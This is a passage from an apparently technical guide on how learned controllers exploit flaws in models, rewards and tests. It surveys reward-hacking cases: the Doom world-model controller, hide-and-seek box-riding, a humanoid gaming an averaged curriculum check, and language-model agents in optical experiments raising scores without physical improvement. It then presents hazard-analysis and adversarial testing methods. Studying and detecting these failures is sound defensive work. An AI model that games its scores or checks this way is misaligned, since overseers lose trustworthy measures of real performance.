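The averages cover 15 runs, with standard deviations of about 3,000, so the 18 per cent gain for the cross-entropy method is uncertain. The penalty's effect on Adam is much clearer, since without it Adam's plans drove the simulator into unstable states. On an easier task, swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart with a single motor, neither optimiser exploited the model and the penalty did not noticeably change the plans. Exploitation was worst where a powerful optimiser had many actions to adjust. Although replanning at every step lets a controller correct its course, it also made exploitation worse, because the optimiser resumes from its previous solution and so optimises each action further.

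When Boney and colleagues let the system alternate between acting and refitting its model, it learned quickly but stopped improving after about ten episodes, probably because the penalty also discourages the unfamiliar actions that would have improved the model. They argue that a planner will not exploit errors in the autoencoder itself, because the autoencoder learns the slope of the log-density directly. However, their experiments used the squared penalty above, which the planner can optimise like any other term in the score, so their results support the claim more than their theory does.

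### A learned game with missing fireballs

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a scene from the video game Doom. The player dodges fireballs that monsters throw from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded games played with random actions and used them to train two networks, one to compress each image and another to predict the next compressed image and whether the player dies. They then evolved a small controller using those predictions in place of the game.

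"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a controller trained inside a learned model of a Doom game. In early trials, the controller moved in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed, which is impossible in the real game. The controller received the model's internal memory as an input, so the evolutionary search that trained it could find movements that pushed this memory into states where the model's predictions were wrong.

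Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the model's predictions more random. They raised its temperature, a setting that controls how widely the model samples from the possible outcomes it predicts.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
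| Random controller | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fire, whatever the controller does. Nearly every controller then gets a nearly perfect score, so evolution does not select for dodging. In the early trials, by contrast, the controller's own movements caused the error, but in both cases the resulting controller fails in the actual game.

The extra randomness worked, although results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 556 steps at a temperature of 1.15. Finding the right temperature took tests in the real game. An engineer who chose it by the score inside the model would have picked 0.10, which gave the worst controller of the five.

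### Hand-written simulators and real hardware

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the Doom case as one of 26 accounts of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their developers. The researchers chose accounts that were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common such cases are, but it gives useful detail on how people noticed each fault.

Several cases involve hand-written simulators. In the best known, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise. The seekers received the opposite score. Dharna and colleagues report that in an early version without boundaries, the hiders picked up a wall and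 ran away behind it for ever. Baker and colleagues then confined the game and penalised players who left the area.

In a simulated game of hide-and-seek studied by Baker and colleagues, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes after about 25 million games. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and ten million games later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the yard. The researchers expected no further strategies, but at 380 million games the seekers began climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding it across the yard to the shelter. The simulator let players push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, and a player holding the box underneath took it along. A real person standing on a box could not move it this way because they would have nothing to push against. The hiders also found that by pushing a ramp into a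 corner at the right angle they could force it through the wall and out of the game.

Because of this long delay, anyone testing the seekers at 300 million games would have found no box-riding, even though the flaw that permits it was in the simulator from the start. When the riding appeared, it only slightly increased box movement, one of the statistics that Baker and colleagues tracked.

Learned controllers in the strategy game StarCraft II exploited the software around the simulator, according to an account Jakob Foerster gave Dharna and colleagues. Rewards were rising and the team thought training was going well. When they looked at the games, they found that the controllers had moved their units out of the area where they could control them. The game's built-in AI then took over the units and fought competently. The developers fixed this by changing how the simulator handled its boundary.

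Such exploitation also occurs in physical hardware. In an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002, an evolutionary search connected transistors on a circuit board to make an oscillator with a steady 25-kilohertz signal. One circuit earned a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, which was too short to reveal the fluctuations. The description of the operating conditions was also incomplete, because it left out the computers.

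### Rewards that leave something out

An objective can have the same kind of gaps as a plant model. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how the effects of such gaps change as the optimiser gets stronger. They defined a true reward in each of four simulated settings and wrote nine flawed substitutes in total. They trained controllers on the substitutes and scored them on the true rewards. They measured strength mainly by the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

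| Setting | Flaw in the substitute reward | Did true reward fall? | Was there a sharp threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
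| Epidemic policy | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari game | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

In the third traffic case, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the controller drives some of them. Controllers with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Controllers with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake. Average journey time also rose, because the people on the ramp were stuck. Average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow as long as cars rarely stop on the ramp, as in ordinary driving.

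The glucose controller gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved the simulator. Every five minutes the controller receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses. Pan and colleagues trained it to minimise a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, then scored it on expected cost. They used prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so one avoided visit would cover about 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more overall.

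Whether this counts as a failure depends on whose objective is used. Pan and colleagues take the position of a patient who can't easily afford insulin, but a richer patient might prefer the larger network's treatment. The true reward also declined without a sharp threshold, so the traffic results are better evidence of sudden failure. The glucose result shows that a controller can improve on a respectable clinical measure and still leave some patients worse off.

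Stronger optimisation sometimes helped. When controllers were rewarded for surviving in the Atari game without shooting, larger networks flew better and also scored more points. But some controllers found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running, so they earned a high reward without flying.

Controllers can also exploit rewards written by language models. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot hand trained to open a pair of scissors. The reward, written by a language model, included a term for openness, and the trained hand held the scissors slightly open, collecting reward at every step without completing the task.

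### A humanoid trained in stages

The gaps can also lie outside the reward, as Bora (2026) shows in *Beyond Reward Hacking* with the training record of a simulated humanoid. For rough terrain, Bora removed a penalty on turning the waist because it came from the settings for a robot that turns with its hips. After training, the waist stayed at its 45-degree limit on every step. Yet this controller had a higher average reward than the corrected one (27.4 compared with 25.7) and a lower fall rate (2.8 per cent compared with 5.3).

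If a reward has no term for a joint, the joint's position depends on its small side effects on the rest of the score. When turning the joint further always raises the score slightly, the best position is as far as it will go. Bora corrected this by giving the waist a commanded angle to follow, with the angle set to zero half the time.

A smaller fault came from the reward for matching a commanded speed. When the robot was told to stand still, this reward was $\exp(-v^2/\sigma^2)$, where $v$ is the actual speed and $\sigma$ is 0.5 metres per second. A robot moving at 0.2 metres per second still received 85 per cent of the maximum. Near zero, the lost reward grows with the square of the speed, so even a slight benefit outweighs it if the benefit grows in proportion to speed. Stepping forward makes balancing a little easier, so the robot crept forward whenever it was supposed to stand. Adding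 a penalty proportional to speed reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

Training also included a leg-lifting exercise, which became harder each time the tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The robot kept both feet on the ground, and its lifting hip missed the target by about 1.03 radians. If the miss lasts for 30 per cent of the motion, it adds only $1.03\times0.3/10$, or 0.03 radians, to the average. The logged error was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, so the program raised the difficulty seven times in a row, about as fast as its rules allowed. Bora recommends testing the largest error of any joint that moves and checking directly that the foot has left the ground.

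These findings come from one training run in simulation by one researcher. The percentages might differ in a second run, but the explanations for the waist, the drift and the averaging are based on short calculations that anyone can check against another robot's reward.

### Optical experiments with language-model agents

Most of the evidence so far consists of individual cases, but *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often exploitation occurs. Four language models ran simulated optical experiments: laser beam shaping, surface measurement with projected patterns, and interferometry, which reconstructs the phase of light waves from their interference. At each step the model chose an action and received a score computed from the observations. The researchers separately measured physical performance against a reference that the model never received. They counted the decisions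 after which the score rose by more than its measurement tolerance but physical performance did not improve by more than its own tolerance.

| Instruction to the model | Score alone | Score and physical residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid action | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Put an immediate rise in the score first | 39.0% | 1.9% |

The residuals separately measure how far the experiment departs from particular physical conditions. In beam shaping, for example, the score did not fully count light that fell outside the intended area, but a residual measured it. In surface measurement, the score could rise as the covered area grew, even when the added area yielded no valid depth readings.

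The study covers 7,486 valid decisions. Its percentages include decisions after which physical performance stayed level, so they are not rates of harm. Increasing optimisation pressure by telling the models to put the score first raised the rate by about 15 percentage points when they had only the score, and by one point when they also had the residuals. In a separate test, reporting the residuals as a single combined number cut the rate from 39.5 to 11.6 per cent, and reporting them separately cut it to 2.3 per cent.

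Xu and colleagues then ran some of the chosen procedures on real instruments without further adjustment. In the main surface-measurement set-up, the procedure chosen with residuals used 60 per cent of the available projections on average, compared with 96 per cent for a standard sequence. These results support the procedures, but the exploitation rates come from the simulations.

### Signs of exploitation

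The most direct sign of exploitation is a score that rises while an independent measure of the outcome falls or stays level. The outcome can also worsen while the score stays level. When Pan and colleagues let a traffic controller choose its accelerations more finely, the substitute reward hardly changed but the true reward fell. Exploitation can occur even when the two measures have agreed in the past. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the substitute and true rewards were positively correlated, yet controllers still raised the substitute reward while lowering the true one.

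The independent measure can itself be wrong. In Bora's training logs, the humanoid's foot appeared to reach 61 to 69 per cent of its target height, but only because the random variation added during training kept tipping the foot onto its toe. Without that variation, the foot did not lift at all. Bora's push test was flawed for a different reason. It reset all the robots together and pushed them after the same delay, so every push came at the same point in the stride. From one side, a push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88 per cent of the robots, while a push of 2 metres per second knocked over only 50 per cent. With random timing and pushes from four directions, the same two speeds knocked over 3 and 47 per cent of walking robots.

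A score in the model is also suspicious if it is far above any score achieved on the real plant. The best published result for the real Doom scene was an average of 820 steps, so an average of 2,086 in the model was reason for doubt before anyone tried the controller in the game.

Engineers can also look at where the controller operates. A joint or valve that stays at its limit, or a command that jumps abruptly, may indicate that the specification doesn't penalize this behavior. It may also be good control, since the fastest way to move many plants from one state to another is to hold an actuator fully open and then fully closed. An engineer can tell the two apart by checking which term in the specification accounts for the position, and the specification had no such term for Bora's waist.

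Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad controllers automatically by comparing each new controller's actions with those of a trusted one. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a bad controller as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. Scores ranged from 45 to 89 per cent, and every detector they reported scored below 60 on at least one task. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 controllers. A new controller can also differ greatly from the trusted one because it is better, so a large difference does not always indicate a fault.

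Watching the system was enough to reveal the fault in the StarCraft controllers, and an oscilloscope revealed the one in the radio circuit. Both faults were present nearly all the time. But an engineer may never see a reactor controller enter a dangerous region if it does so only after an unusual batch of feed.

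## Finding the omissions a controller could profit from

An engineer can find many omissions before training a controller. The engineer first writes down what the specification assumes, then carries out a hazard analysis and compares the model with plant records. The next step is to rank the omissions by how much harm a controller could do by exploiting them. Finally, the engineer can train policies to expose errors in the model.

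### Recording the assumptions

Each of the four parts of a specification rests on assumptions, many of them so familiar that nobody has written them down. A useful record gives each assumption, the reason for believing it and the circumstances that would make it false. For the polymerisation reactor, it might begin like this:

| Part | Assumption | Reason for believing it | What would make it false |
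|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Every kilogram of polymer is worth the same | Past product met the quality standard | Running hotter than before, which changes the length of the chains |
| Plant model | Growing chains terminate equally fast in thick and thin liquid | The plant has always run at low polymer concentration | Running at high concentration, where the gel effect begins |
| Safety requirements | A limit on the outlet temperature protects the whole tank | Stirring keeps thin liquid at an even temperature | Thick liquid with hot spots far from the sensor |
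| Operating conditions | The jacket can always reach 300 kelvin | The cooling water has been cold enough so far | A hot day, or another unit drawing on the same water |

The way the controller runs the tank can make the first three assumptions false. The controller can't cause a hot day, but it can let the tank get so hot that only full cooling with cold water will bring the temperature back down.

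The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how such a record could help. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that the sensors in the spacecraft's legs gave false landing signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running yet. The software engineers then started it earlier to spread the load on the processor. When the false signals came, the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A note that the requirements assumed a later start would have given the engineers a reason to check before changing the start time.

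Other assumptions are hidden in the simulator's code. If every training run ends after 200 steps, a controller isn't penalized for leaving the tank about to overheat at step 200. If the code caps the temperature at 500 kelvin to keep the calculation stable, it also caps the predicted damage. An engineer can find many of these assumptions by searching the code for fixed limits and default values. Leveson and Thomas also advise recording any losses that the analysis deliberately excludes. For example, a controller trained without a penalty for pump wear can wear out pumps without lowering its score.

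### Hazard analysis with STPA

In a traditional hazard analysis, engineers ask how each component could fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every component works as designed but the combination is dangerous. This makes it suitable for analyzing model exploitation, where the controller does what training selected it to do. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions and missing design requirements among the causes that STPA can help engineers anticipate.

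The handbook divides STPA into four steps. In the first, the engineers name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions, so the engineers can't dismiss one just because those conditions are rare. For the reactor, the losses might be injury, damage and lost production, and one hazard is that the contents become too hot for the jacket to bring back under control. The engineers then invert the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the contents must stay within the range the jacket can control.

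The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which parts of the system command which others and what feedback they receive. Operators set the reactor's production target, the learned controller sets the initiator feed and the jacket temperature, and measurements flow back. An engineer can add the training program above the controller, with changes to the policy's parameters as its commands and the score as its feedback. If the score comes from a model without the gel effect, the diagram will show that the training program receives no feedback about that effect.

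Drawing the diagram also requires deciding where the system ends. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that failures involving several working components often result from drawing this boundary too narrowly. A boundary around only the reactor's tank and controller would leave out the other units that share its cooling water.

In the third step, the engineers look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* works through these for a reactor with a catalyst valve and a cooling-water valve. The table below applies the same four headings to the polymerisation reactor. The last column is an addition to STPA that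 directs the analysis towards omissions a controller could learn to exploit.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Why the specification might reward it |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not lower the jacket temperature while a concentrated mixture is heating up | The model predicts that the temperature will level off, and cooling would slow production |
| Given | The controller raises the initiator feed while the mixture is concentrated | The model predicts more product at a manageable temperature |
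| Wrong time or order | The controller starts full cooling too late | Waiting increases output, and the model always provides a jacket at 300 kelvin |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The controller ends full cooling as soon as the outlet cools | Production recovers sooner, and the model has no hot spots |

Each entry becomes a constraint on the controller. In Thomas's example, the computer must open the water valve within X seconds of the catalyst valve opening. STPA shows that such a limit is needed, but the engineers must calculate X from how fast the reaction heats up. If their model leaves out the gel effect, the limit will be too long for a concentrated mixture.

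In the fourth step, the engineers work out why each unsafe action might occur. The controller may have an incorrect estimate of the plant's state, for example because a sensor is faulty or its signal arrives late. The engineers also consider cases in which the controller gives the right command but the plant does not carry it out, perhaps because a valve sticks.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more. In one of Thomas's examples, an existing analysis of a blood gas analyser listed 75 possible causes of accidents, and a student using STPA found 175 with less effort. These comparisons come from the method's advocates, and a longer list is not necessarily better. Thomas also cites a blind study by the Electric Power Research Institute in which only STPA found the scenario behind a real accident. This is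 stronger evidence because the analysts did not know the scenario in advance.

There is less evidence for systems that use machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Jatho and colleagues, who used STPA on a drug-prescription monitoring system and a face-recognition system and found unrecognised hazards in both. Neither system controls a physical plant, and Bloomfield and Rushby still call for new hazard-analysis methods suited to AI. STPA also can't supply missing physics, so someone doing the analysis has to know that thick polymer reacts differently.

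### Searching for unknown scenarios with ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without any fault, such as an automatic brake whose camera works but cannot tell a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard groups scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers make known hazardous scenarios safer by changing the design or restricting the system's use. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios so that they can treat them the same way.

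Engineers can start the search from a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the specification or in the performance of a component, or from a triggering condition, which is a circumstance that turns such a weakness into dangerous behaviour. Although the standard doesn't apply to chemical plants, the same reasoning works for the reactor. An engineer who knows that the model lacks a gel effect can look for circumstances that would raise the polymer concentration, such as a higher production target or an unusually reactive batch of monomer. The engineer can also start from a hot day and look for every part of the specification that depends on cold water.

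This reasoning finds only scenarios that someone can imagine, so engineers also test under widely varied conditions. Suppose they vary monomer purity, water temperature, starting concentration, production target and sensor drift, with four levels of each. There are 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen runs cover every pair of levels for any two of these factors. Those runs may still miss a hazard that requires three particular conditions at once. Engineers have to do the runs on a pilot plant or in a better simulator, because tests in the model used for training can't reveal what that model omits.

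Carmakers can collect many scenarios from ordinary traffic. A plant's history is less useful for a new controller, which may put the plant into states that the old one never did. Engineers therefore need to repeat the search whenever they substantially retrain the controller. ISO 21448 also covers judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Comparing the model with plant records

Plant records can reveal omissions that nobody thought of. The engineer starts the model from a recorded state, gives it the recorded actions and compares its predictions with the measurements that followed. Predictions one step ahead show where the model goes wrong, and predictions over several hours show whether small errors build up. The engineer should use records that were not used to fit the model, since fitting reduces the error on the records it uses.

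An average over all the records can hide the errors that matter. Suppose the model's temperature error is typically 0.5 kelvin in 99,950 records, but 8 kelvin in the 50 records with high polymer concentration. The root-mean-square error, the usual average, is 0.53 kelvin, compared with 0.50 kelvin if those 50 records were as accurate as the rest. Sorting the errors by concentration reveals the problem. The engineer can also sort by temperature, valve position and stage of operation. Start-ups, shutdowns and alarms deserve particular attention because they take the plant through unusual states, and engineers often remove them when they clean data for training.

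Errors that keep the same sign in one region suggest a missing effect, while errors that scatter evenly around zero may just be noise. A heat balance is a useful check on the reactor because any heat from the reaction that the jacket and outlet don't carry away must warm the tank. If the measured heat repeatedly exceeds what the model's reaction rate would produce, the model probably underestimates the reaction.

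Evidence of an omission sometimes lies outside the process data. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. When a real aircraft brakes to a stop, its nose dips slightly. The simulator did not reproduce this movement, so pilots kept braking longer and harder than necessary. The repair bills pointed to the omission, which someone who looked only at the recorded flights might never have noticed.

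A model's agreement with the plant's records is evidence of its accuracy only in the states those records contain. To check whether the records cover the states a candidate policy would visit, the engineer can run the policy in the model and count how many records resemble those states. If the policy spends a tenth of its time at concentrations the plant has reached for only one hour in a million, good average agreement is almost no evidence that the model is accurate for that policy.

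### Ranking the omissions

These steps may produce dozens of omissions, too many to study in detail. Ranking them by expected harm, which is the past frequency of each multiplied by the harm it does, can mislead badly because a controller can change how often some of them occur. In an invented example, no controller can influence the frequency of omission A, but the frequency of omission B depends on what the controller does. The model leaves out the harm from both and rewards an action that makes B much more frequent.

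| Omission | Cost each time | Past frequency | Past cost per step | Frequency under the new controller | New cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 step in 100 | 0.01 | 1 step in 100 | 0.01 |
| B | 1,000 | 1 step in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 step in 100 | 10 |

At past frequencies, the expected loss from A is ten times that from B, but under the new controller, the expected loss from B is a thousand times that from A. The ranking reverses once B becomes more than ten times as frequent as before, long before it reaches 1 step in 100. Because the model assigns no loss to B, a gain of only 0.001 per step could be enough for training to favor the action that causes it, although the real loss is 10,000 times as large.

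Estimated frequencies can be unreliable even without a new controller. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose cells were expected by the manufacturer to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

It is better to rank omissions by how often a controller could cause the effect, whether doing so would raise its score, and how much harm would result. An engineer can estimate the first two by adding a temporary reward bonus for entering the region, training a policy in the model, and measuring how often the policy goes there. Repeating this with smaller bonuses shows how large the bonus has to be. If a tiny one is enough, a slight change to the reward or stronger training might lead the policy there without it. Because the test runs in the model, it can miss a region that only the real plant can reach. Omission A still belongs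 in the overall risk assessment, but training cannot make it more frequent.

### A game between a model and a policy

The methods so far depend on someone thinking of an omission or on records that happen to contain it. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, train a policy to search for the model's errors. They set this up as a game in which one player adjusts the model and the other chooses the policy whose predicted value is furthest from its real value:

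$$\min_{\hat P}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)\big|$$

If the model player reduced this largest gap to $\varepsilon$, the earlier $2\varepsilon$ bound would hold for the policy that scores best in the model. Model fitting usually minimises average prediction error instead, which does not guarantee the bound.

Nobody can play this game directly, because it would require the real value of every policy. Dann and colleagues therefore measure errors one step at a time with a third component, called a critic. This is a neural network that assigns a number $D(s,a,s')$ to each transition from state $s$, under action $a$, to next state $s'$. Training pushes its numbers up for real transitions and down for those the model predicts. A limit on how steeply $D$ may change as $s'$ changes stops the numbers from growing without bound. For an ideal critic, the remaining difference is the Wasserstein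 distance:

$$W(s,a)=\max_D\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[D(s,a,s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\big[D(s,a,s')\big]\Big)$$

This is the smallest average distance the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. If the plant and the model are both deterministic, it is the distance between the predicted next state and the real one.

### Turning model error into a reward

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard description of a reinforcement-learning task and consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Dann and colleagues define an Error-MDP that keeps the states, actions and transitions of the real system but uses the one-step model error $W(s,a)$ as the reward. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning method can then train a policy that steers the system to where the model is most wrong.

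Their main theorem relates this policy to the original game:

$$\max_\pi\big|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\gamma L\,\max_\pi\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,W(s,a)$$

Here $L$ is the maximum rate at which the predicted value changes with the state, and $d_\pi$ is the visit frequency of policy $\pi$ in the real system. The result follows from the value-error identity, because an error of $W$ in the next state changes its predicted value by at most $LW$. Suppose the reactor model's next temperature is wrong by 2 kelvin in the gel-effect region, the predicted value changes by at most 5 per kelvin, and a policy's discounted visits to the region add up to 10. With $\gamma=0.99$, the region can contribute at most $0.99\times5\times10\times2=99$ to the gap for that policy.

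The theorem proves only an upper bound, although Dann and colleagues call the relationship a duality. The policy that collects the most error may not be the one whose value the model misjudges most, because errors can cancel or concern something that doesn't affect the reward. They give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator can safely leave it out, but the model then makes an error whenever the television is in view, so a policy could do well in the Error-MDP by staying near it. A noisy flow meter could mislead the search in the same way.

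The bound also requires a finite $L$, which is hardest to guarantee in the most dangerous situations. Dann and colleagues show that $L$ is finite if rewards vary smoothly and small differences between states grow by less than a factor of $1/\gamma$ at each step, which is growth of about 1 per cent when $\gamma=0.99$. In a thermal runaway, small temperature differences can grow much faster. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the bound may still hold during a runaway, but this result doesn't establish that it does.

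### Choosing new data

Existing records are often a poor basis for the game. For a fixed data set, the corresponding bound contains a factor $\kappa$, which is the largest ratio of a policy's visit frequency for any state-action pair to that pair's share of the data. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the reactor was in the gel-effect region for one in a million of the logged hours, and that a new controller's visit frequency there is 10. Then $\kappa$ is at least ten million, which makes the bound useless. If the policy visits a state-action pair that is missing from the data, no finite $\kappa$ exists.

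Dann and colleagues therefore collect new data where the model is wrong. Their practical method repeats four steps:

1. Run the current data-collecting policy on the real system and record the transitions.
2. Train the critic to separate the real next states from the model's predictions.
3. Train the model to make its predictions harder to separate from the real ones.
4. Train the policy to seek out transitions with large errors, then use it to collect the next batch.

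If the critic wrongly assigns a large error to a state, the policy visits it and the new data correct the mistake. An error the critic misses isn't corrected this way, because the critic's estimate doesn't lead the policy to that state.

A policy rewarded only for finding errors might find irrelevant ones, such as those that arise when a robot that has already fallen over tumbles. Dann and colleagues therefore add the ordinary task reward, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near zero, the policy searches for errors anywhere, and with a large $\alpha$ it stays close to states that a competent controller would visit. In a safety-critical plant, a large $\alpha$ may steer the search away from states that the current reward discourages but a later controller will reach. The search may also neglect the aftermath of an upset, which contributes nothing to production but which an emergency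 controller has to handle.

### What the experiments found

In a small demonstration, an agent had to cross a square divided by a wall with a narrow gap, where a strong wind pushed it downwards. Randomly collected data included little from the gap, and the first model predicted the wind badly. The critic identified the wall and the gap as having the largest errors. With more data from those places, the model predicted the wind well.

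Dann and colleagues then tested five simulated control tasks. They deliberately started with data that had few examples from sensitive regions, such as contact with the ground or joints near their limits. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction errors over the whole range of states and in the sensitive regions alone.

| Task | Overall, ordinary fitting | Overall, game | Sensitive regions, ordinary fitting | Sensitive regions, game | Reduction in sensitive regions |
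|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 | 2.20-fold |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 | 1.55-fold |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 | 1.86-fold |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 | 1.86-fold |
| Half-cheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 | 1.74-fold |

The error in the sensitive regions fell by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.2. In the pendulum task, the overall error rose, which may be acceptable given the better accuracy where it matters. But the comparison favours the game, because it could collect new data while the ordinary model received only the biased initial data. Even randomly chosen new data might have produced some of the improvement. A fairer test would have given both methods the same number of new transitions.

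A second experiment comes closer to this. Both methods collected data for a million steps in four control tasks, the game by rewarding a mixture of task reward and model error, and the other method by using task reward alone. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the resulting simulators and tested them in the original environments. Policies trained with the game's data came close to the best possible score on all four tasks, while those trained with the reward-seeking data failed on three. In the practical version of the method, the final simulator is a second model fitted in the ordinary way to the game's data, so the better results are probably due mostly to the choice of data.

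Searching for errors too aggressively made the results worse. On the hopper task, Dann and colleagues limited how much extra weight the training could give to difficult examples. The error in sensitive regions was 0.077 with a limit of 3, but rose to 0.119 and varied more between runs with a limit of 10. Both were lower than the 0.140 from ordinary fitting.

### Limits on a real plant

All the "real" systems in these experiments were simulations. In the five-task comparison, the researchers could also sample from any state and action, which nobody can do with a full-scale reactor. A million steps would also be impractical, because they would take more than eleven years at one step every six minutes.

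A policy that seeks model errors is also dangerous to run on a plant, because it drives the plant toward the states engineers understand least. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that some applications restrict where new data can come from, and suggest giving more weight to the relevant parts of an existing data set. They did not test this, and reweighting cannot add transitions missing from the data.

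It is safer to use a more detailed simulator as the "real" system and a faster model for training. The search then finds places where their predictions differ. If both leave out the gel effect, the one-step error from that omission is zero, so it doesn't guide the policy toward states where the effect matters. Two simulators built from the same textbook equations may share many omissions, even if their code is very different.

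A small laboratory reactor can supply real transitions at lower risk, but it loses heat much more easily than a large tank. A one-litre vessel has ten times as much surface for its volume as a cubic-metre tank of the same shape. The engineer could therefore find that the reaction speeds up in thick liquid without the small reactor coming near a runaway. The engineer would have to put the measured reaction rate into a model of the large tank to see the danger.

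### Training at several strengths

Omissions that all these checks miss may still show up under stronger optimisation. To look for them, the engineer keeps the specification fixed and varies the strength of optimisation, which is conveniently measured by the number of training steps. A sensible range might run from a hundredth of the planned number to ten times the planned number, with several runs from different random starting points at each level. The engineer records the states each controller visits, its score in the model and its result in an independent test, then compares the score with the test result.

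If the score and the independent result diverge, the controllers saved during training show roughly when exploitation began. Examining every run matters because an average can hide one bad controller among several good ones.

The earlier example with 1,000 candidate policies, one of them bad, shows the benefit of going beyond the planned strength.

| Draws in each run | Chance that at least one of five runs picks the bad policy |
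|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

If the engineer planned to use ten draws and tested with only ten per run, five runs would probably miss the problem. Five runs of 1,000 draws would almost certainly reveal it. In this simple example, 500 runs of ten draws would work equally well, because every draw is independent. Real training builds on its earlier results, so a long run can reach behaviour that no number of short runs would find. In the hide-and-seek experiment, box-riding appeared only after 380 million games. Developers who planned to stop at 100 million would have discovered it by testing to ten times that length.

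Strength also depends on factors other than the number of training steps. Some of the traffic controllers described earlier failed when they had larger networks or could choose their actions more finely, and the planner for the half-cheetah failed with one optimiser but not with another. The engineer should vary these factors separately and test the resulting controllers both in normal operation and under the unusual conditions found in the hazard analysis.

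The independent test has to be kept separate from the specification's development, because an engineer who keeps revising the specification until the test result looks good is optimising against that test too. In their optical experiments, Xu and colleagues withheld the physical reference from the language models and checked that their findings held under 25 combinations of measurement tolerances. They also used 90 problems for development and a separate 270 for the final tests.

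When a test reveals exploitation, the engineer can replay the controller's run in both the model and the more accurate system to find where the two first diverge. The divergence usually points to the missing effect, which the engineer adds to the assumption record. After correcting the specification, the engineer needs to repeat the tests at every strength, because closing one gap may make another the easiest way to raise the score.

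## Searching for disturbances that make a trained controller fail

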